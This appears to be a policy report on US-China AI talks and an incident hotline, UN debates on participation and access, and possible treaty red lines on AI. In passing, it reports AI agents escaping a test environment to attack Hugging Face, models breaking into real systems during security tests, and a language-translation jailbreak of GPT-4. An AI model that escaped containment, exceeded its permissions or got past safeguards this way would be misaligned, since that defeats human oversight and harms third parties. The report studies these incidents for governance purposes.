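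Bessent expected discussions within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. The first dialogue was in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent focused there on creating a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Xi then visited Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI. Late that night the White House announced an agreement, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both texts, which are nearly identical.

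| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
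| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name for the technology. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The Trump administration uses "SI" to mean all AI, but the difference would matter if anyone read "SI incidents" as covering only systems that surpass people.

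The countries promise very little in either text. The dialogue is for exchanging views, and the countries had agreed to create the channel but could not yet use it. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. They also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

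The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent told an American audience that the countries were setting up a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks so that AI always remains under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

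A day later Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, and neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list that a machine has drawn up.

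The presidents' meeting in November produced a general principle. There seems to be no public record that the two governments held the separate AI dialogue session they had promised for that month, or announced that the incident channel was open. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the summit itself as the session. The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to meet.

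The link with trade talks got the AI dialogue scheduled and gave it a senior American sponsor, but it is also a weakness because it exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. The United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, though the talks survived this time.

### How an incident channel would work

The governments have not published a design, but researchers have. The most useful is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of IAPS, the think tank that also studied the Hugging Face attack. They describe it as provisional.

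Their trigger is a sudden event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised. The event must also endanger life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. An AI agent attacking power grids in several countries would qualify, as would a criminal group stealing a frontier model's weights and spreading them around the world. A model that slowly becomes less accurate would not qualify, and neither would an attack that is clearly the work of the other government, which should be handled through other channels.

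By this standard, the Hugging Face attack might not have triggered a notice, because Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents without any large-scale response. That may be the right result for an emergency line, since officials will stop reading it if it carries every breach. But without a notice, China would have learned nothing through the line about the best-documented loss of control so far. Elmgren and Koh propose regular exchanges outside emergencies, which would partly make up for this and keep the line working.

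In the United States, the State Department could send and receive notices, with technical support from CAISI, which already knows the main developers. The department already exchanges notices about weapons with other governments through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the latter could lead so that messages reach technical staff faster. The authors prefer civilian agencies because military contacts between the two countries tend to break down when relations worsen. So far, however, Bessent's Treasury has been the public face of the American effort.

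A notice would contain technical facts about the incident. Elmgren and Koh want both countries to use a common template, which they could adapt from existing incident databases and the OECD's reporting framework. An official might describe what the system is doing, which software it exploits, where it has spread and what has slowed it down. The sender would not have to say who was to blame or reveal how it found out. Sending a notice would be voluntary, and the country receiving it would not owe a concession in return.

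False alarms are harder to plan for. The recipient might take an honest mistake for a trick, or start shutting down systems that were never in danger. Elmgren and Koh's design reduces this risk by putting experts at both ends and keeping accusations off the line. It would also help if senders could mark a first notice as unconfirmed and later correct or withdraw it without penalty. Otherwise officials will wait until they are certain, and by then it may be too late.

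A correct notice can also fail if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible nuclear missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached them. An AI channel could fail in the same way if its messages reached a foreign ministry and went no further.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose a permanent forum to support the channel. The two countries would use it to define incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notices, and review each incident afterwards. These reviews could also examine why a false alarm occurred. Godek and Elmgren model the forum on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. A coordinating group would oversee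 smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering both civilian and military AI.

### A modest exchange of methods

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, ask for less. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share how they test for dangerous abilities, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and keep models contained. The talks would first cover cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure.

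The proposal is distinctive because it involves no bargaining. Each country would adopt the precautions it found useful, regardless of what the other did. The model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because neither president made human control depend on the other's promise. Export controls would stay off the agenda, as would Chinese access to the latest American models, which is too politically sensitive in the United States. The experts could discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, but the United States would not press China to restrict them, because China would see that as an attempt to hold back a competitor.

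Others want the talks to achieve more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese development and place modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander, who cite both proposals, consider them too ambitious until the two sides trust each other more.

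Their caution fits the record since Geneva, and the September agreement to "exchange views" looks much like what they recommend. But a purely parallel exchange does little about the race. If a company shortens its tests because it fears a Chinese rival, learning about Chinese testing methods may improve the tests it still runs, but it will not give the company more time.

The exchange and the incident channel also depend on each other more than the choice between them suggests. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow urgent contact between meetings, and officials who have compared their testing methods are more likely to understand a warning. An incident channel requires both sides to agree on at least a few definitions, which is a small negotiation and probably worth having.

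### Whether a crisis line prevents anything

One objection to a hotline between Washington and Beijing is that it does not prevent accidents. It would not have kept OpenAI's agents in their test environment, and it puts no duty on any developer. Governments might also cite it as a reason to do nothing else.

The usual reply is that a hotline prevents the second disaster, in which one government mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. The Soviet Union could otherwise have thought the United States was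 entering the war. An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory and attacks Chinese hospitals would create similar ambiguity, and the two governments would have less time to clear it up.

The American experience with China is less reassuring. Elmgren and Koh report that China did not answer hotline calls after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate line between the defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. That line went unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. China also cancelled several sets of military talks after Pelosi's visit, including meetings under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren take as their model. Those meetings resumed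 in 2024, but they did not take place when tension was highest.

Elmgren and Koh propose keeping the AI channel civilian, technical and in regular use, and excluding hostile acts by either state from its scope. This should help when a criminal group or a malfunction is plainly responsible, but less in the first hours of a serious cyberattack, when the victim often cannot tell whether it faces a runaway agent or a foreign intelligence service. A call would be most valuable in those hours, but political leaders may also be least willing to answer then.

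A government also cannot warn its rival about a problem nobody has noticed. OpenAI discovered its agents' escape several days after Hugging Face had learned of the attack, so in July the American government would have had no warning to send. Elmgren and Koh admit that both countries' domestic incident reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they would open the channel now and improve those systems along the way. The narrow international arrangement therefore depends on the national rules that are supposed to accompany it. Unless American law makes developers monitor their systems and report incidents quickly, Chinese officials may hear about the next escape from its victims.

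## The case for universal participation and equal access

Talks between Washington and Beijing leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations. Many of their governments argue that rules for a global technology are legitimate only if every state helps to write them, and that safety rules must not shut out countries that are late to develop AI. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

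### Why participation and access go together

In that debate, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that AI will affect every state, so every state should have the opportunity to shape its rules (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). But a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 members, mostly developing countries, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

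Including countries that have no AI industry today would also help with enforcement. Companies can build or rent data centres in many countries, so a limit on training would eventually need to be enforced there too. Governments are less likely to spend money enforcing rules they had no part in writing.

One worry is that a cap on training would lock some countries out of advanced AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing models. American and Chinese companies could go on selling models above the cap, while a laboratory in Lagos could never train one. Although the cap would apply equally to everyone, it would preserve the lead that the United States and China had when it took effect.

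Exempting latecomers from the cap would not work, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a poor country trains it, and American companies could move their training to wherever the exemption applied. But a country that accepts the cap has a fair claim to something in return, and the obvious offer is access to the technology it has agreed not to build.

### China's proposals

China is the most powerful supporter of this view. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, as Tanner and colleagues report. Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation. President Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his Shanghai speech to safety. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control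 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, took these ideas to the Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua reports that Fu defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. He argued that such groups create a security risk by producing incompatible standards and systems. He called for cross-border cooperation on emergencies, action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and human control over final decisions in military uses. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for these efforts, with a larger say for developing countries. Xinhua's report mentions no compulsory tests, inspections or limits on training, so Fu seems to have been more specific about who should govern AI than about what developers must do.

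In November, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published a much sharper warning in Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also gave a more everyday reason for common rules. In 2026, single flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and the response was late partly because countries disagreed on which flaws to report and when to disclose them.

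The essay's remedies are milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants a safety line that nobody may cross, but does not want a single regulatory model. Cooperation would begin with uncontroversial projects such as disaster relief, public health and climate warnings, while rich countries helped poorer ones with computing power, training and lightweight applications. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it does nothing to contain frontier models. If the threat to human survival is as serious as Qing Yuan suggests, talks about those models probably can't wait for the easier projects to succeed.

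China is also an unusual spokesman for latecomers, because it is behind the United States but far ahead of everyone else. Its complaint about small circles covers American export controls on chips, which restrict Chinese developers much more than those in, say, Bangladesh. With 29 founding signatories, the organisation is not universal, although Fu invited others to join. Qing Yuan names both the organisation and the UN as important platforms but does not explain how they would divide the work.

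### What other governments asked for

Developing countries took different positions in September. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went furthest in seeking international law, calling for a UN convention on AI and saying that a common legal framework was long overdue. The day before, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had joined the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for Africa to have a stake in shaping the rules and linked this to the continent's minerals. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, also raised minerals and backed a proposed fund for capacity-building. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. That gives it some bargaining power, though less over AI than over electric cars, since most cobalt goes into batteries. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman,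 focused on technology transfer, skills and affordable access.

Pakistan came closest to combining safety with access. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a slowdown allows only a handful of approved companies to train large models, those companies can also decide who uses them and at what price.

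Other leaders were more worried about the rules than about AI. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected regulation in advance and promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and its own strategy. His position is fairly close to the American one, but two months later India voted for a Russian text on the UN's role in AI.

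### The vote in the Second Committee

All UN members discuss economic and development questions in the Second Committee. In late November, the committee approved the Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

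The draft has 13 paragraphs. It would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, support the UN's Panel and Dialogue, and call for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour. According to RAPSI (2026), a Russian legal news agency, the draft also covers technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, and digital sovereignty (roughly, a state's control over its own data and networks). Neither account mentions any duty for the developers of frontier models.

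Most of the objections that governments gave in public concerned procedure.

| Government | Stated objection or reservation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches | Substance |
| EU, with Ireland speaking | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process too early | Procedure |
| United Kingdom | It lacks consensus | Procedure |
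| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Mainly procedural | Procedure |
| Mexico (voted in favour) | States should respect the mandates the Panel and Dialogue already have | Procedure |
| Zambia (abstained) | Nobody has secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue | Substance |

Governments that object to procedure may in fact object to substance. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said some states opposed the priority given to helping developing countries and the concern that a few countries and companies hold most of the technology. But he also said that governments had complained during the negotiations about parallel talks, selective quotation from the summary of the first Dialogue, and too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had removed the most problematic passages. The United States evidently thought some of the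 bias towards particular technologies remained.

Opposition to the draft's text and sponsor, rather than to a UN role, seems to explain the 57 votes against it. Norway voted against it two months after launching a Call that asks UN members to explore an international institution. In February, the Assembly had approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, over strong American objections (AP, 2026). The draft supported the same Panel but won the votes of only 79 countries, fewer than half of the UN's members.

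### What access would mean in practice

According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN Panel attributes the AI divide to a lack of capacity to influence how the technology develops, as well as to a lack of products. A country where everybody can use a chatbot may still be unable to test it, adapt it or train its own.

Computing capacity is the most expensive part. A national cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million and could train a model past 10²⁴ FLOP in about eleven days, based on the price and speed that Scher and colleagues use for sixteen chips. The cluster would be very useful to a country's universities, but its supplier would want to know what people train on it. Monitoring is easier if the chips stay in the supplier's data centre and researchers use them remotely, because the supplier can measure each job and stop it.

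Evaluation expertise means having people who can test a model, along with the tools and access they need. One country's expertise also benefits others. Researchers at Brown University showed in 2023 that translating harmful requests into Zulu and other languages with little training data often got past GPT-4's safeguards, a weakness that a tester working only in English would have missed. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative to pool evaluation resources worldwide.

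Users of a hosted model send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer or its government can cut them off, as happened to foreign customers of Claude Fable 5 in June. Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain OpenAI's agent in the Hugging Face incident, so such models can be useful for defence, but attackers get the same permanent access to them.

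Training people is the cheapest of these, although some of them will move abroad for better pay.

| Form of access | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Use in a bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Remote computing time | Yes, at once | Good |
| Chips delivered to the country | Only with difficulty | Moderate, if inspectors can visit |
| Hosted models | Yes, at once | Good |
| Open-weight models | No | Poor |
| Evaluation expertise | No | Better given freely |
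| Training for researchers and officials | No | Better given freely |

Evaluation expertise should come without conditions because a country that cannot test a model cannot carry out many of its safety duties. Suppliers could most usefully trade access to remote computing and hosted models for a promise of restraint.

### The nuclear bargain as a guide

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is built on such a trade. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them (Article II) and accept inspections (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI), a duty that falls mainly on the nuclear powers. Article III links access to inspections by allowing members to supply nuclear material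 to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material is subject to inspection.

An AI version might require a country with no frontier developer to declare its large clusters, refuse to host training above an agreed threshold without international approval, admit inspectors and report serious incidents. In return, the country would receive a guaranteed amount of remote computing time and access to hosted models at a fixed price. The United States and China would accept the same threshold and inspections at home. This would be their equivalent of Article VI, except that the duty would start at once.

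Recipient countries would also need protection against being cut off arbitrarily. If Washington could end access overnight for reasons of its own, few governments would give up anything lasting in exchange for it. The agreement could require a finding by a neutral body before a supplier cuts anyone off, except in an emergency. It could also let countries use several suppliers.

The nuclear bargain has often disappointed those who accepted it. In 1974 India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers then tightened their export rules, and many developing countries complained that this broke the treaty's promise, in Article IV, of access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India, still outside the treaty, from the rule that a buyer must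 accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. India thus got much of the access that members had been promised in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have the same problem if suppliers offered outsiders equally good terms for commercial or strategic reasons.

Late-comers also have less bargaining power than they did in 1968. Sweden could probably have built a nuclear bomb, so its promise not to was valuable. Most countries could not train a frontier model this decade, and the United States and China may not offer much for a promise that is so easy to keep. Late-comers' bargaining power should grow as training gets cheaper and data centres spread. A Gulf state with cheap energy and large data centres can already ask for much more than Burkina Faso can.

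For the poorest countries, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer may be a better model. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals. Governments agreed in 1990 on a fund that paid these countries' extra costs, and China and India joined afterwards. Extra time would not suit frontier models, for the same reason that an exemption would not, but money for inspection, testing and attending meetings would directly address Zambia's complaint.

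### Deadlock and the sponsors' motives

A rule that requires the consent of 193 governments may never come into existence. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has only 65 members, but it works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since 1996. Supporters of universal participation can reply that the General Assembly decides by majority, and that it set up the Panel despite American opposition to the choice of members. But the Panel does not oblige governments to do anything. A majority can also adopt a treaty, but the treaty does not bind states that refuse to join. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

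Universal participation doesn't require every state to help write the first draft. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967. Smaller states on an 18-nation committee then got the promise on disarmament moved from the preamble into the body of the treaty, and the General Assembly endorsed the result by 95 votes to 4 in June 1968, ten months after the drafts were presented. The two leading AI powers could do something similar, though the American government would first have to drop its opposition to global rules.

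Some sceptics object to the sponsors more than to the principle. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026), Chumakov presented the Russian draft as a stand against a monopoly by chosen states or companies. That position also suits Russia because it is under Western sanctions and has fallen behind in AI. The draft covers only non-military uses, and a year earlier Russia had joined the United States in opposing two UN resolutions on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). China could use the Shanghai organisation to spread its own standards and products.

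These suspicions are reasonable, but they apply to the other side as well. Xiao notes that some in Washington see the Shanghai organisation as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals that had 24 signatories by the end of June. A government that runs its hospitals on hosted models from the United States or China gives that country a way to put pressure on it. The 118 states outside the main initiatives were already outside them before Russia or China took up their cause, and they can accept help without aligning themselves with the country that provides it. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call in September.

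## Which uses and capabilities can states agree to prohibit?

A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that states prohibit outright instead of trying to manage. Some proposed red lines cover acts that are already illegal almost everywhere, such as using AI to make a biological weapon, but others would be new, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves.

### Four things a ban can cover

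The simplest ban prohibits an act, such as attacking a hospital's computers, which is a crime in most countries whether or not the attacker uses AI. Courts know how to deal with such crimes, but they usually act only after the harm is done, such as the loss of patient records.

A ban on a use of AI can let a court stop a project before it starts. Suppose a government wants to track everyone in a city with cameras and face recognition. The cameras and the software may both be legal, but a rule can forbid combining them for that purpose. The rule needs to define surveillance in a way that leaves out harmless uses, such as counting the people in a station. It probably also needs some exceptions, because many voters would want the police to be able to search for a kidnapped child.

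A ban on a capability or behaviour applies to the system itself, so it mainly binds the developer. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website by supporters of such bans, explains that a ban on use leaves a system technically able to do what is forbidden. A ban on behaviour requires the system to be designed so that it never does it, even if a user asks. A ban on capability would be stricter still, because a model that always refuses may keep the dangerous knowledge, and users of an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

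These bans need definitions precise enough to test. The same article suggests identifying what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then studying cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication, in which a system copies or improves itself without human approval, suits this method because its actions are identifiable. Power-seeking is harder to define, since a system that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its task. Even self-replication has a grey area. If an engineer tells an agent to start ten copies of itself to share a job, it's unclear whether that permission extends to any copies those ten start.

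A ban on development applies earliest. Like the proposed treaty against superintelligence, it has to rely on something measurable in advance, such as training compute or data, so it will stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Moving a ban from the harmful act back toward development gives states more time to prevent harm, but makes it harder to define exactly what is forbidden.

### One rule on biological weapons, drafted four ways

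A rule against biological weapons could take any of these forms. The wording below is only illustrative.

| Object of the ban | Draft rule | Who must obey | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Nobody may make, acquire or use a biological weapon | Everyone | When someone starts to make or acquire one |
| Use of AI | Nobody may use an AI system to help make or acquire a biological weapon | Users and deployers | When someone seeks the help |
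| Capability | Nobody may release a model that can give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, even after someone tries to remove its safeguards | Developers | Before release |
| Development | Nobody may train a general-purpose model on listed data about dangerous pathogens without a licence | Developers | Before training |

The drafts give different answers in borderline cases.

| Case | Act | Use of AI | Capability | Development |
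|---|---|---|---|---|
| A would-be attacker gets a plan from a chatbot but never buys materials | Perhaps an attempt | Violation | Violation by the developer, if the help was substantial | Depends on the training data |
| A vaccine laboratory uses a model to study a dangerous pathogen | Legal | Legal | Legal if novices cannot get the same help | Legal with a licence |
| A novelist asks for a realistic plot about an outbreak | Legal | Legal | Legal if the answer would not help an attacker much | Depends on the training data |
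| A stranger retrains an open-weight model so that it stops refusing | Legal | Legal until someone seeks help with a weapon | Violation by the original developer, and by the stranger if they release it | Depends on the training data |
| A model picks up dangerous knowledge from ordinary textbooks | Legal | Legal | Violation if it can help enough | Legal |

The bans on the act and the use depend on intent, so they don't cover vaccine laboratories or novelists. But a company that sees only a chat can rarely judge intent, and an attacker can pretend to be a novelist. The capability draft avoids that problem, but the parties have to agree on how much help is "substantial" and whether to compare it with a search engine, a textbook or no help at all. The development draft is probably the easiest to check, since an inspector can compare the training data with a list, but it burdens legitimate research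 and misses models that learned from textbooks.

A ban on use and a ban on capability would complement each other fairly well. The ban on use would punish people who want a weapon, and the ban on capability would make them less likely to find a model that helps.

### What the weapons conventions already forbid

States have previously expanded a ban on using weapons to cover earlier stages. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its 189 parties promise not to help anyone else acquire such weapons (Article III) and to prevent anyone from developing them on their territory (Article IV).

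The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention faced the same dual-use problem as AI regulators, because a laboratory may need a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine. They made the ban depend on purpose. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the ban covers only types and quantities of agents that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it would apply to a pathogen designed with AI.

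The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works in much the same way. According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the organisation that oversees the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits. It need not appear on any of the treaty's lists, so a new poison suggested by an AI model would be banned as soon as somebody made it for use as a weapon. Because people can lie about their purpose, the treaty also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit the stated purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention, describes this requirement as a protection against abuse of the purpose test.

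An AI rule could not easily copy the second test, because models do not come in quantities. A test of purpose alone would permit every frontier model, since all of them have many legitimate purposes. The nearest equivalent may be a test of who has access. Detailed laboratory help fits a peaceful purpose when it goes to verified research institutes, but not when it goes to anonymous users.

Somebody would also have to decide which models a ban covers. Switzerland raised a similar problem about equipment when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Because little equipment is useful only for biological weapons, Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself what equipment the treaty covered. The United States objected that a state should not make that decision alone.

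Both conventions bind states, but Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws that prohibit terrorists and other private actors from acquiring such weapons. None of these texts mentions a company that releases a model without intending to help anyone make a weapon. A government could argue that the duty to prevent in Article IV already covers such a model, but other governments need not agree.

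### Cybercrime law and Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Cybercrime law has a similar gap. Parties to the Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on the subject, make it a crime to intentionally break into or disrupt computers. They also criminalise making or selling programs designed mainly for such crimes, with an exception for authorised security testing. A general-purpose model is not designed mainly for crime, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. If a criminal directs an agent to do the same, existing law applies.

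The EU's AI Act bans specific uses of AI. Its Article 5, which lists them, has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's global turnover, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The original list has eight entries, most with a limit or exception.

| Prohibited practice | Main limit or exception |
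|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so that they act differently | Only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation | Only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Social scoring | Only if the resulting treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to the original behaviour |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
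| Collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases | No general exception |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Real-time biometric identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and imminent threats to life |

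Two more bans were due to apply from December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

All eight original entries concern what people do to other people with AI. None limits a system's capabilities, as The Next Web points out. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, and research before a system reaches the market. These exceptions show how much negotiation even a ban on uses requires among countries that already share a court and a charter of rights.

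Bans on behaviour already exist too, such as China's rules on what chatbots may produce, though those rules also serve censorship.

A new treaty would add to existing law if it banned a use that is currently lawful, as the EU did with social scoring, or if it placed a duty on developers that does not depend on anyone's intent. Repeating the existing ban on making biological weapons would add almost nothing.

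### How much AI helps attackers

The case for going beyond existing law depends partly on whether AI makes attacks easier. For biology, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial of the kind Luca Righetti wanted. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 who could use AI models and the internet completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet, which is not a significant difference.

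The group with AI did somewhat better on most tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It also can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who need help with different things.

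The models have also improved since the trial. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. This is the company's precautionary judgement about its own product. It doesn't measure what a novice could do with the model in a laboratory, and a new trial would be more informative.

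The evidence on computer attacks is more worrying. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results. Models became much more capable over the following year. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet.

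These cases show that current models can break into real systems with little human direction, but there is no comparison group to show how much AI adds to the damage attackers do. Testers may give a model more time and computing power than most criminals have. Defenders also use the same models to repair flaws. Comparing the number of successful attacks before and after a model's release would help, but many victims never report an attack.

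The case for restricting AI systems themselves is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A person with a plan for a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill, so existing controls can still stop them at several points, but an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end. States are nevertheless less likely to agree on restricting systems to prevent cyberattacks.

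### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known campaign for such bans, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Managed by two non-profits, CeSIA and The Future Society, it asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). More than 300 have now signed.

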